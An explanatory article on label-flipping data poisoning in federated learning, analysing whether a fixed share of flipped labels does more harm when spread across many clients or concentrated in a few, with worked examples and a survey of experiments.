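# Many Slightly Corrupted Clients or a Few Heavily Corrupted Ones: Label Flipping in Federated Learning

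## Federated training and label flipping

Federated learning is a method for training one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold separately. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameters, but not the data, to a central server, which merges the parameters from all clients into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google uses it to predict the next word on its phone keyboard, Gboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

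The number of clients depends on the type of federated training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device training, where the clients are phones or other small devices, from cross-silo training, where they are typically organisations. A cross-device system may have as many as ten billion clients, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in each round of training. A cross-silo system has between 2 and 100, and most of them take part in every round.

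Clients keep their data private and send the server only their trained parameters, so the server cannot check the data for wrong labels. Label flipping exploits this. A malicious client replaces correct labels in its training data with incorrect ones, for example by marking spam as legitimate mail, and then trains exactly as the server instructed.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues also introduced the standard training procedure, federated averaging (FedAvg), which runs in rounds. At the start of round *t*, the server holds a model with parameters $w_t$, a long list of numbers. It chooses a set of clients $S_t$ and sends them $w_t$.

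Each chosen client then trains on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch *b* of examples, works out how the model's average error *L* on that batch would change with each parameter, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w; b)$$

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. The client repeats this for batch after batch until it has gone through its whole dataset some fixed number of times. It then uploads its final parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$ for client *k*, and the server takes a weighted average:

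$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

A client's weight is its number of training examples, $n_k$, divided by the total number that the chosen clients hold. A client with 2,000 examples counts twice as much as one with 1,000. The server broadcasts the average as the model for the next round.

The number of steps a client takes between download and upload matters a good deal. If every client takes one step, using all of its data as a single batch, averaging the clients' models gives the same result as averaging their gradients, and the round amounts to one step of ordinary training on the chosen clients' pooled data. McMahan and colleagues call this special case FedSGD. Clients in FedAvg normally take many more steps. In one of their experiments, each client held 600 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and went through them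 five times in batches of ten, taking 300 steps before uploading its model.

The extra local work reduces communication. With the images distributed at random, a convolutional neural network (a model suited to images) reached 99% accuracy after 20 rounds of FedAvg, compared with 626 rounds of FedSGD. But after 300 steps a client's model has moved a long way towards fitting that client's own labels, including any wrong ones, and averaging such models no longer produces the model that pooled training would have. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a bad result if they had started from different random parameters, but did better on the full training set than either network alone if they had started from the same ones. In FedAvg, the broadcast at the start of each round provides that common starting point.

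Client sampling makes the number of malicious clients vary from round to round. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) simulated 50 clients, 5 of them malicious by default, with the server using 5 clients in each round. If the server draws them uniformly at random, about 58% of rounds contain no malicious client. In other rounds two or three of the five may be malicious, a far larger share than the 10% in the population.

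### Clients with similar data and clients with different data

If a dataset is split among the clients at random, their data is similar apart from sampling noise. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID. Each client's expected average error then equals the average error over the whole dataset, so honest clients' updates move the model in roughly the same direction.

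Real clients are rarely so alike. Avent and colleagues list several ways in which they differ:

- Some labels are more common with some clients (pictures of kangaroos come mostly from Australia).
- The same label goes with different-looking inputs, as when parked cars are covered in snow in one region only.
- Clients hold very different amounts of data.
- Clients give the same input different labels, because their tastes or local usage differ.

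The last case makes attackers harder to identify, because an honest client with unusual labels and a malicious client with flipped labels can send the server similar updates.

To see how much heterogeneity matters, McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so that most clients saw only two of the ten digits. With the same settings, FedAvg needed 229 rounds on this split, up from 20 on shuffled data. FedSGD needed 483, so the extra local training still helped, but its speedup fell from a factor of about 31 to about 2. Honest clients in this split disagree strongly with one another even before an attacker flips any labels.

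### Untargeted and targeted flipping

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes three rules an attacker can use to flip labels. The random rule replaces each label with a random one. With classes numbered from 0 to *L* − 1, the inverse rule changes label *l* to *L* − 1 − *l*, so among ten digits a 0 becomes a 9 and a 4 becomes a 5. The target rule assigns a label that the attacker has chosen.

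The random and inverse rules usually serve untargeted flipping, whose aim is to lower the model's accuracy across the board. They do so in different ways. Random labels mostly add noise, while the inverse rule is perfectly consistent: every 0 becomes a 9, and a client that applies it throughout teaches the model a definite wrong answer for each digit. (With an odd number of classes the middle one maps to itself, so even a client that applies the rule to everything leaves some labels correct.)

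Targeted flipping relabels one source class as one target class. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Tolpegin and colleagues had malicious clients label all their dog images as cats. The attacker wants the finished model to mistake dogs for cats but otherwise behave normally, since an attack that ruins the whole model is easier to notice.

Because the aims differ, overall test accuracy is a natural measure for untargeted flipping but can be badly misleading for targeted flipping. When 40% of the clients in the dog-to-cat experiment were malicious, the model's accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, but it no longer recognised any dogs. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so even total failure on dogs can directly lower overall accuracy by at most ten percentage points. Researchers therefore report the share of the source class that the model still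 recognises (its recall) or the share of source-class inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target (the attack success rate).

Avent and colleagues use "targeted attack" and "backdoor attack" interchangeably, but Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) distinguish them in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Plain label flipping changes the labels but not the inputs. A backdoor often involves a trigger, such as a small mark that the attacker adds to training images along with a false label, so that the model errs when the mark appears.

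### Corrupted data and corrupted updates

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning, in which a malicious client corrupts its data but follows the training procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker takes over the client's side of the procedure and can send the server any parameters, such as random numbers or the honest update with its sign reversed. Computer scientists call a participant that can send arbitrary values "Byzantine", a term from the study of failures in distributed computer systems.

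Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that only adds up the clients' updates with fixed weights can tolerate even one Byzantine client. Plain averaging, where the weights are equal, is a simple example. If *n* clients send vectors and the attacker knows what the others will send, it can make the average equal any vector *v* by submitting *nv* minus the sum of the others' vectors.

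A label flipper can upload only what honest training would produce from some set of labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function max(*x*, *y*), whose gradient with respect to either input is 0 or 1 whatever the data. A model poisoner can still report a gradient of 1,000, which a data poisoner has no way to produce. Model poisoning can therefore reproduce every data-poisoning attack, but not vice versa, so a robustness theorem for Byzantine clients may cover far worse behaviour than label flipping can cause.

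Flipping labels is easy. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model and no access to the training software, so a non-expert can do it. This affects how many clients an attacker can realistically control. For large cross-device systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, where earlier work on untargeted attacks had assumed 20% to 50%. Their figures are judgements based on surveys and discussion among experts, and they don't apply to small federations, where a single bad client may be 10% of the total if there are only ten.

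Researchers often include label flipping among the attacks they use to test defences against Byzantine clients, and they tend to use its most extreme version. In the experiments of *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), for instance, each malicious client inverted the label of every example in every batch. Such tests can measure the effect of adding more malicious clients, but not the effect of each one flipping only some of its labels.

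The usual defense against Byzantine clients is robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average with a rule that limits how much outlying updates can change the shared model. A trimmed mean, for example, sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest, and averages the rest.

### Client share and flip share

Two numbers describe how a label-flipping attack is distributed. The client share, *c*, is the fraction of participating clients that are malicious. The flip share, *ℓ*, is the fraction of labels that each malicious client flips in its data.

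Take ten offices that jointly train a spam filter. Each office has 1,000 emails that its staff have marked as spam or legitimate, and all ten offices take part in every round. An attacker wants to flip 800 of the 10,000 labels, and can do so in several ways:

| Malicious offices | Client share *c* | Labels flipped in each | Flip share *ℓ* | Labels flipped in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 800 | 80% | 800 |
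| 2 | 20% | 400 | 40% | 800 |
| 4 | 40% | 200 | 20% | 800 |
| 8 | 80% | 100 | 10% | 800 |

The overall flip rate, *c* × *ℓ*, is 8% in every row. The attack at the top of the table is concentrated, and the one at the bottom is spread.

A targeted attack can't always use the whole table. If 300 of an office's 1,000 emails are spam and the attacker only wants to relabel spam as legitimate, *ℓ* cannot exceed 30%. The attacker then needs at least three such offices to reach 800 flips. The same limit applies to the dog-to-cat attack. If a client has equal numbers of images in ten classes and relabels all its dog images, its flip share is only 10%.

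In *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*, Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024) use the two middle rows, 20% of clients flipping 40% and 40% flipping 20%, to ask whether a fixed number of flipped labels does more harm when spread across many clients or concentrated in a few. They knew of no earlier research on this question, and most of the work they found on label flipping in federated learning was about detecting the attack.

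There are reasons to expect either answer. With two malicious offices, the eight honest ones outweigh them in the average, and *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, cites evidence that averaging can dilute mislabelled data until the attack does little. With four malicious offices, only six are wholly honest. But each of those four still has 800 correct labels out of 1,000 and may well train a decent filter. An office with 40% of its labels wrong is not far from guessing, and the single office in the top row, with 80% wrong, trains the filter to let spam through and block real mail.

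## The overall flip rate and when it is not enough

With equal-sized clients, the overall flip rate *r* = *c* × *ℓ* is 8% both when 40% of the clients flip 20% of their labels and when 20% flip 40%. Bhatnagar and colleagues call this product the label-flipping rate and compare each model's accuracy under spread and concentrated attacks at the same rate.

In a simple form of federated training, *r* alone determines the damage, so those two attacks are equally harmful. Real training differs from this form in several ways, and each difference can make one split more harmful than another.

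### Unequal clients and the ceiling on *r*

If clients hold different numbers of examples, each client's flip share counts in proportion to its share of the data:

$$r = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\ell_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that client *k* holds, *n* is the total over all clients, and $\ell_k$ is client *k*'s flip share, which is zero for an honest client. FedAvg uses the same weights $n_k/n$ to average the models when every client takes part.

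Suppose one of the ten offices training a spam filter has 5,500 emails and the other nine have 500 each. If the large office is malicious and flips 20% of its labels, it corrupts 1,100 of the 10,000 emails, so *r* is 11%. If a small office is malicious instead and flips all of its labels, *r* is only 5%. The share of malicious clients is 10% in both cases.

A client can flip at most all of its labels, so ℓ cannot exceed 1 and, with equal-sized clients, *r* cannot exceed *c*. For example, an attacker with 5% of the clients cannot flip 8% of the labels. With unequal clients, the limit on *r* is the malicious clients' share of the examples, so one large office out of ten can corrupt 11% of the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit for data poisoning in very large networks of phones at about 0.1% of clients, so *r* would also be at most about 0.1% in those networks.

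The ceiling also limits which splits one can compare. At *r* = 10% the client share can be anything from 10% to 100%, but at *r* = 72% it must be at least 72%, so the attack can't be concentrated in a few clients. Bhatnagar and colleagues varied *c* and *ℓ* in steps of ten percentage points. Their grid has four settings with *r* = 10%, ranging from one client in ten flipping all its labels to every client flipping a tenth of them. It has only two with *r* = 72%, in which 80% of clients flip 90% of their labels or 90% flip 80%.

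An attacker with a fixed set of clients flips the most labels by setting ℓ to 1, but may choose a lower value to avoid notice. *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (2021) gives this reason for testing flip shares of 25%, 50% and 75% as well as 100%. In that experiment, a flipped label always took an incorrect value. If an attacker instead replaces labels with random draws from ten classes, a tenth of the draws will match the correct label, so replacing every label gives a flip share of only about 90%.

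### When only the overall rate matters

Take FedSGD, the single-step version of FedAvg, with every client taking part. Write $e(w; x_i, y_i)$ for the error of a model with parameters *w* on example *i*, whose input is $x_i$ and whose label, correct or flipped, is $y_i$. Client *k* computes the average gradient over its own set of examples $P_k$ and steps against it:

$$w_{t+1}^k = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n_k}\sum_{i \in P_k} \nabla e(w_t; x_i, y_i)$$

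The server then multiplies each client's model by $n_k/n$ and adds them up. The $n_k$ in the weight cancels the $n_k$ in the client's average, which leaves

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla e(w_t; x_i, y_i)$$

This is a sum over examples, and it does not depend on which client holds which example. McMahan and colleagues use this identity to derive FedAvg from ordinary gradient descent.

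Now suppose that every example is a random draw from the same distribution, and that a malicious client picks the labels it flips at random. Let $G(w)$ be the expected gradient for a correctly labelled example and $\tilde G(w)$ the expected gradient for a flipped one. A fraction *r* of the examples have flipped labels, so the expected result of the round is

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{t+1}] = w_t - \eta\left[(1-r)\,G(w_t) + r\,\tilde G(w_t)\right]$$

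The bracket depends on the corruption only through the overall flip rate *r*. If 40% of clients flip 20% of their labels, the bracket is 0.6*G* + 0.4(0.8*G* + 0.2*G̃*). If 20% of clients flip 40%, it is 0.8*G* + 0.2(0.6*G* + 0.4*G̃*). Both equal 0.92*G* + 0.08*G̃*.

The equality also holds over repeated rounds. The server is in effect running gradient descent on the pooled dataset. If the examples are drawn at random and exactly 8% have flipped labels, the pool has the same statistical properties however the examples were grouped. The two attacks therefore give the same probability distribution over final models after a whole training run.

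The argument has four premises:

- Every client takes part in every round.
- Each client takes one step per round, using all its data.
- Clients' examples come from the same distribution, and so do the examples that attackers flip.
- The server takes a plain average, weighted by the number of examples.

FedAvg in its usual form drops the first two.

Small batches alone weaken the argument little. If each client takes one step on a random batch, and every batch is the same fraction of its client's data, the expected gradient is unchanged. The batches do add noise, and slightly more of it in a spread attack, because the number of wrong labels varies from batch to batch when a client has flipped a tenth of its labels but not when it has flipped all of them.

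The third premise fails when clients hold different classes. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), half of the clients, with 50.1% of the weight in the average, had almost no success in making a model mistake circles for donuts, while three clients that held 64.3% of the circle images had a little success. The fourth premise fails if the server uses a robust aggregation rule, because the output of many such rules can change sharply once the number of malicious clients passes a threshold. It also fails if the server gives every client equal weight. The relevant rate is then the simple average of the share of labels each client flips, so a small office that flips all of its labels counts as much as a large one that does so.

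The worked examples from here on are derived from the definitions above, not from published findings, and experiments may give different results.

### Many local steps

Dividing the same data among more clients can change the final model even without an attack. Tepavčević, Jakovetić and Savić (2026), in *One-shot Distributed Learning via Weighted Averaging with Server-side Information*, trained small neural networks on features of CIFAR-10 images and averaged them once, together with a model the server had trained on 8,192 images of its own. When they raised the number of clients from 2 to 512 while keeping the clients' data at 32,768 images in total, accuracy fell from 85.59% to 80.66%.

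Part of the explanation is that several small steps on random batches do not, on average, lead to the same place as several steps on the full data. *Sharp Bounds for Federated Averaging (Local SGD) and Continuous Perspective* (2021) calls this gap the iterate bias. It is always zero after one step, but after more than one it can be nonzero even if the client starts at the best possible parameters, so that extra local steps carry the client away from them. Averaging more clients doesn't remove this kind of gap, because averaging *m* independent models divides their variance by *m* but has no effect on any bias that they share (*Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization using an Approximate Newton-type Method*, 2013).

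It helps to consider the effect of local training on flipped labels in the limiting case, where each client trains until it has fitted its own data as well as it can and the server averages the resulting models once. *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization* (2012) studies this procedure as the "average mixture algorithm", and McMahan and colleagues treat it as one endpoint of the family of methods that includes FedAvg. They note that in the worst case the averaged model is no better than one trained by a single client.

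Let $w(0)$ be the model that an honest client arrives at and $w(\ell)$ the model that a client with flip share ℓ arrives at, ignoring sampling noise. Let $g(\ell) = w(\ell) - w(0)$ be the distance that flipping moves a client. The server's average is

$$(1-c)\,w(0) + c\,w(\ell) = w(0) + c\,g(\ell)$$

The attack therefore shifts the shared model by $c \times g(\ell)$. If *r* is fixed, *c* equals *r*/ℓ, and the shift is

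$$r \times \frac{g(\ell)}{\ell}$$

The ratio *g*(ℓ)/ℓ measures how far a client moves per flipped label. If it rises with ℓ, each flip has more effect when the client has many others, so a concentrated attack moves the shared model further. If it falls, a spread attack moves it further. If it is constant, only *r* matters. The ratio is constant in the single-step case above, since one step moves a malicious client by an amount proportional to ℓ.

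The ratio depends on the model as well as the data. Suppose that 95% of the emails containing a certain phrase are spam, and each office learns from its own emails how strongly the phrase indicates spam. If an office flips a random fraction ℓ of these labels, the fraction marked as spam becomes

$$0.95(1-\ell) + 0.05\,\ell = 0.95 - 0.9\,\ell$$

If the model stores this fraction directly, *g*(ℓ) is −0.9ℓ, the ratio is constant, and averaging gives 0.77 at *r* = 20% for every split. Tepavčević and colleagues prove more generally that, for averages of yes-or-no data with squared error, the mean of the clients' estimates, weighted by sample size, exactly equals the pooled-data estimate for any number of clients.

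A logistic model instead stores log-odds, which it adds up. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so for an honest office they are ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Zero means even odds, and a negative value means that the phrase counts as evidence of legitimate mail. The table shows the server's average of the fractions and of the log-odds at an overall flip rate of 20%, along with the share of offices where most of the relevant labels are wrong.

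| Client share *c* | Flip share *ℓ* | Average fraction | Average log-odds | Offices with a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.77 | 1.65 | 0% |
| 33% | 60% | 0.77 | 1.84 | 33% |
| 25% | 80% | 0.77 | 1.91 | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.77 | 20% |

The most widely spread attack lowers the log-odds most, from 2.94 to 1.21, because log-odds are very sensitive to a few exceptions in otherwise clean data. Flipping the first 20% of an office's labels lowers its log-odds by 1.74, but raising the flipped share from 40% to 60% lowers them by only 0.73. An attacker who wants to reduce the model's confidence should therefore flip labels in clean offices, where each flip has a larger effect.

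However, concentrating the flipped labels in fewer offices reduces the damage only until ℓ reaches about 80%. The damage increases again towards 100%, because a model trained at an office where nearly all the labels are wrong starts to become confident in the wrong answer.

The size of the effect depends on how clean the data was. If only 70% of the emails with the phrase had been spam, the honest log-odds would be 0.85. At the same overall flip rate, the fully spread attack would reduce this to 0.49 and the fully concentrated one to 0.51, which is almost no difference. With 99% spam, the spread attack gives 1.35 and the concentrated one 2.76.

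None of the splits in the table would change how the filter classifies an email from this phrase alone, since all the averaged log-odds are still positive. If all offices take part, or if the malicious ones flip everything, the sign changes only when *r* passes 50%. With ℓ at 80%, the sign changes only when malicious offices make up about 71% of the total, an overall rate of about 57%. A spread attack can damage the model's confidence much more than a concentrated one without damaging its accuracy more, at least on inputs with strong evidence.

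Clients in FedAvg take more than one step per round but stop before fitting their data completely, and the result tends to fall between those two extremes. Suppose that in each round every office starts from the shared log-odds, takes five full-batch steps with a learning rate of 1, and sends the result to the server. If 20% of the offices flip all their labels, the shared value settles at about 1.33, compared with 1.21 for one step per round (the same as pooled training) and 1.77 for complete local training. If every office flips 20% of its labels, the shared value settles at 1.21 regardless of the number of steps, because local training moves every office toward the same value. More local training therefore gradually protects the logistic model from the concentrated attack but not from the spread one.

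#### Why squared error is different

Many local steps don't always break the equivalence between the two kinds of attack, and the exception helps explain where the difference comes from.

Suppose client *k*'s error is a parabola with its minimum at $x_k$ and curvature *a*. After *K* gradient steps from a shared starting point *w*, the client's parameter is

$$x_k + (1-\eta a)^K (w - x_k)$$

If *a* is the same for all clients, averaging these gives the same expression with $x_k$ replaced by the average of the clients' minima. The number of steps affects how quickly the shared model approaches that average, but not where it ends up.

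In *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, Patel (2025) works out the derivatives that show how this applies to labels. For a linear model with squared error, the curvature depends only on the inputs, so flipping labels moves the minimum in proportion to the number of flips but does not change the curvature. If all clients have the same input distribution, the average of their minima depends only on the overall flip rate *r*, and so does the final model, regardless of the number of local steps.

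Patel also proves a more general bound for parabolic errors in many dimensions. The distance between the point where FedAvg settles and the model that minimizes the clients' average error is at most proportional to the largest difference in curvature between clients times a measure of how far apart their minima are. This distance is zero if the clients' curvatures are the same or if clients take only one step.

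For logistic error, the curvature at any given parameters is also the same whichever label an example has, but it changes as the parameters move. An honest office and a malicious one start from the same model, but their parameters then move toward different values and pass through regions of different curvature. The average therefore depends on how the flips are distributed across offices.

In practice, even squared error gives slightly different results for different clients, because their inputs differ by chance. Tepavčević and colleagues give an example in which an input *Z* is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model tries to fit $Z^3$ with a straight line through the origin. The best slope is 3.4. A client with *n* examples underestimates it by about 72/(125*n*) on average, and averaging more clients of the same size doesn't remove this error. The error is about 0.0006 with 1,000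 examples, which would hardly matter beside any serious attack, but nearly 0.06 with ten.

#### Accuracy bounds that depend on the product

El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025), in *Poison to Detect*, derive a bound that contains both the overall flip rate and the effect of local steps. Their clients flip labels for a defensive purpose: if the merged model reproduces a client's deliberate mistakes, the server has probably left other clients out of the average. Each client flips a fraction α of the labels in its rarest class. With *N* classes, that class makes up at most 1/*N* of its data, so its flip share is at most α/*N*. If such clients hold a fraction *f* of all the data, their bound on the loss of accuracy is

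$$C \cdot \frac{f\,\alpha}{N} + O(\eta^2 E^2 \Delta)$$

The first term is an unspecified constant *C* times a ceiling on *r*. In the second term, *E* is the number of local passes over the data and Δ is the average squared difference between one client's gradient and the overall gradient. When ten of twenty clients flipped 35% of their rarest class in a nine-class set of medical images, the ceiling on *r* was 1.9%, and El Mestari and colleagues saw accuracy settle about 2% lower. That fits the bound if *C* is around 1, but they do not fix *C* in advance, so the agreement isn't strong evidence for the bound.

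Although only the product appears in the first term, the second isn't neutral between spread and concentrated attacks. With data that is otherwise alike, a malicious client's gradient differs from an honest one's by $\ell(\tilde G - G)$. Averaging the squared differences over all clients gives

$$\Delta = r(\ell - r)\,\lVert \tilde G - G \rVert^2$$

At *r* = 8%, the factor *r*(ℓ − *r*) is 0.0256 when 20% of clients flip 40% of their labels, 0.0096 when 40% flip 20%, and zero when all clients flip 8%. A concentrated attack makes the clients disagree more, so local training can produce a model that differs more from the pooled one. The bound does not determine whether that model will be better or worse, though local training made it better in the log-odds example.

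Bhatnagar and colleagues found the opposite for logistic regression on MNIST, where concentrated attacks were more effective. Unlike in the example, the server averaged the models ten times instead of once, the training penalised large weights, and the outcome was accuracy across ten digits. The criterion *g*(ℓ)/ℓ describes how far the parameters move, but a large movement may lower accuracy only a little if it mostly reduces confidence in answers that remain correct.

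### Voting

The last column of the table showed a third way for an office to summarise its labels, which is to report only the more common one. Flips don't change this report until they reach half of the office's labels. The ratio *g*(ℓ)/ℓ is therefore zero up to 50%, jumps to its maximum just above that, and then declines because further flips don't change the report again.

Let the server settle each question by a majority vote of the offices' answers. For simplicity, suppose all labels are correct before the attack, there are only two of them, and every office has plenty of relevant emails. To win the vote, an attacker then needs more than half of the offices to give the wrong answer, and each of those offices must have more than half of its labels wrong. Three attacks with the same overall flip rate, 36%, turn out as follows:

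| Client share *c* | Flip share *ℓ* | Offices that vote wrongly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 0% | correct |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | wrong |
| 36% | 100% | 36% | correct |

If every office flips 36% of its labels, each still has a correct majority of 64%, so they all vote for the correct label. If 36% of the offices flip all their labels, the honest 64% outvote them. Only the balanced attack succeeds, because it wastes few flips by corrupting just enough offices just badly enough, much as a party can win most districts by small margins while losing the popular vote.

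Such an attack is most efficient when both shares are just above 50%, which requires an overall flip rate of only slightly more than 25%. Either extreme would need more than 50%. So whether breadth or per-client corruption is worse may have no single answer, even for one model at one overall rate, because a split between the two can do more damage than either extreme.

The threshold is sharp only if each office has enough data. Suppose each office has only five relevant emails, and a malicious office flips each label with a probability of 60%. At about a third of the malicious offices, most labels will still be correct by chance. Only about 41% of all offices then vote wrongly, and the balanced attack fails. With 25 emails each, about 51% vote wrongly, and the attack barely succeeds.

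More classes can also raise the threshold. With ten classes, if the attacker spreads its flips evenly over the nine wrong labels, the correct label remains the most common until ℓ reaches 90%. If the attacker always flips to the same wrong label, ℓ still only needs to be a little over 50%.

Some federated models come closer to voting than FedAvg does. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained random forests, which consist of many decision trees and typically classify by a vote among them, and combined the clients' updates with a bagging method instead of FedAvg. A decision tree can also ignore a minority of wrong labels in a way that a weighted sum can't. A forest need not follow the simple rule, because each client may contribute many trees, and trees that see different subsets of the data can disagree even within one client.

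### Drawing a few clients per round

Even if each client takes only one step, rounds can differ when the server samples clients. Suppose there are 100 equal-sized clients and the server draws 10 at random in each round. The overall flip rate is 10% in every row below.

| Client share *c* | Flip share *ℓ* | Rounds without a malicious client | Standard deviation of the flip rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
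| 10% | 100% | 33% | 9 points |
| 20% | 50% | 9.5% | 6 points |
| 50% | 20% | 0.06% | 3 points |
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 0 points |

When all clients flip 10% of their labels, every round has a flip rate of exactly 10%. When ten clients instead flip all of theirs, about a third of the rounds have no malicious client, 41% have one, 20% have two, and 6% have three or more. In rounds with three or more, at least 30% of the labels are wrong. The chance of at least one such round in ten is about 46%.

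The average flip rate is still 10% for both attacks, and if clients take one full-batch step, the expected update from any given model is also the same. The attacks differ in how much the outcome varies. This variation can matter a good deal if clients train for long enough that the model largely reflects the most recent round, because the final model then depends on which clients happened to take part at the end.

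Suppose 95% of the emails containing a phrase are spam, and each sampled office trains completely before the server averages. If every office flips 10% of its labels, the shared log-odds after each round are 1.82. If ten of the hundred offices flip all their labels, the log-odds depend on how many of those ten were sampled in the last round: 2.94 with none, 2.36 with one, 1.77 with two, and 1.18 or lower with three or more. The concentrated attack therefore does less damage than the spread one after about 74% of rounds, slightly more after 20%, and much more after the remaining 6%. An operator who tests the model after every round and keeps the best version could avoid most of the harm from the concentrated attack in this example. Testing would not help against the spread attack, since it affects every version equally.

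Variation between rounds is more dangerous if a defence relies on most clients being honest. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) begin with the extreme case of a server that samples one client per round. If 10% of clients are malicious, the chance of sampling an honest client in all 50 rounds is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. They then prove how large a sample is enough to keep the number of malicious clients below a chosen limit in every round.

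Let β be the share of malicious clients in the population and α a larger share, below one half, that the server can tolerate in a round. For the limit to hold in all of *T* rounds with a probability of at least *p*, it is enough to sample

$$\frac{\ln\left(T/(1-p)\right)}{D(\alpha, \beta)}$$

clients per round, where

$$D(\alpha, \beta) = \alpha \ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

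*D* measures how different the two shares are. If 10% of all clients are malicious, a sample of about 30 clients is enough to keep the malicious share of every sample within 40% over 100 rounds, with 99% probability. If 30% are malicious, the sample has to be about 410 clients, because a sample of a given size is then much more likely to exceed 40% by chance.

The flip share does not enter this calculation. Allouah and colleagues assume that malicious clients can send anything, so a client that has flipped a tenth of its labels counts the same as one that has flipped them all. They also require fewer than half of the clients to be malicious, so their analysis does not cover the fully spread attack, with *c* at 100%, even though nine out of ten labels in that attack are correct.

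## Experiments that vary both client share and flip share

An experiment that varies only the number of malicious clients cannot separate the effects of client share and flip share, because the overall flip rate rises with the client share. Tolpegin and colleagues, for example, raised the client share from 2% to 50% and found that accuracy fell. Each malicious client relabelled one class out of ten, so the flip share stayed at 10% while the overall flip rate rose from 0.2% to 5%. Accuracy may have fallen because more clients were malicious or simply because more labels were wrong.

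An experimenter can tell these apart only by raising one share while lowering the other so that their product stays the same. Bhatnagar and colleagues did this for seven types of model, and an earlier experiment on identifying computers allows the same comparison at four overall rates. The results differ on which split is worse, even for the same type of model.

### The MNIST grid

Bhatnagar and colleagues divided the 60,000 MNIST training images at random among 10 or 100 clients, so each held 6,000 or 600 images. They tested the shared model on another 10,000 images. The attack was untargeted, and malicious clients flipped labels in all ten training rounds.

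They tested 100 combinations of client share and flip share, with each share ranging from 10% to 100%. Testing these with seven models and two numbers of clients brought the total to 1,400 combinations.

Five of the seven models consist of numerical parameters that a server can average, and for these the server used FedAvg:

- Multinomial logistic regression adds up weighted pixel values to get a score for each digit, and turns the scores into probabilities.
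- A support vector classifier looks for the boundary between classes that leaves the widest margin on either side.
- A multilayer perceptron is a basic neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.
- A convolutional network is a neural network that looks for small local patterns in an image.
- A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network for sequences.

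For the other two, random forests and XGBoost, the server combined the clients' decision trees by bagging. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each new tree correcting errors in the earlier ones.

Bhatnagar and colleagues first tuned the training settings for each model without an attack. They then divided the local training among the ten rounds, so if a model needed 120 passes over the data, each client made 12 passes per round. Clients therefore took many steps per round, unlike in the single-step case, where only the overall flip rate matters. At a batch size of 20, one pass takes 300 steps with 10 clients and 30 steps with 100.

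The table lists test accuracy with no flipped labels and the split that Bhatnagar and colleagues describe as more harmful when the same overall share of labels is flipped.

| Model | Clean accuracy, 10 clients | Clean accuracy, 100 clients | More harmful split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87.3% | 87.5% | Concentrated |
| Support vector classifier | 91.8% | 90.0% | Neither |
| Multilayer perceptron | 97.0% | 94.0% | Spread |
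| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 94.2% | Spread, less strongly |
| LSTM | 98.1% | 95.0% | Direction not stated |
| Random forest | 84.3% | 70.9% | Direction not stated |
| XGBoost | 91.7% | 81.2% | Direction not stated |

Even with correct labels, dividing the data among more clients hurt the tree models most. The random forest lost more than 13 percentage points between 10 and 100 clients, and XGBoost lost more than 10 points. An attack with 100 clients therefore starts from a much weaker random forest than an attack with 10.

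Under attack, the multilayer perceptron's accuracy fell steeply with 10 clients and more gradually with 100. The LSTM behaved much like the perceptron, which surprised Bhatnagar and colleagues because the two networks are built so differently. The convolutional network gave erratic results with 100 clients, and the researchers suggest it was somewhat unstable in that setting.

### Dominance curves

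To compare the two kinds of attack, Bhatnagar and colleagues drew two curves for each model. Write $A_m(c, \ell)$ for the accuracy of model *m* when a fraction *c* of clients each flip a fraction ℓ of their labels. Every combination becomes a point at

$$(c\ell,\; A_m(c, \ell))$$

so the horizontal axis is the overall flip rate and the vertical axis is accuracy. Points with *c* greater than ℓ form the client-dominated curve, and points with ℓ greater than *c* form the flipping-dominated curve. They leave out the ten combinations in which the two shares are equal.

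If the client-dominated curve is lower at a given overall rate, spread attacks did more damage there.

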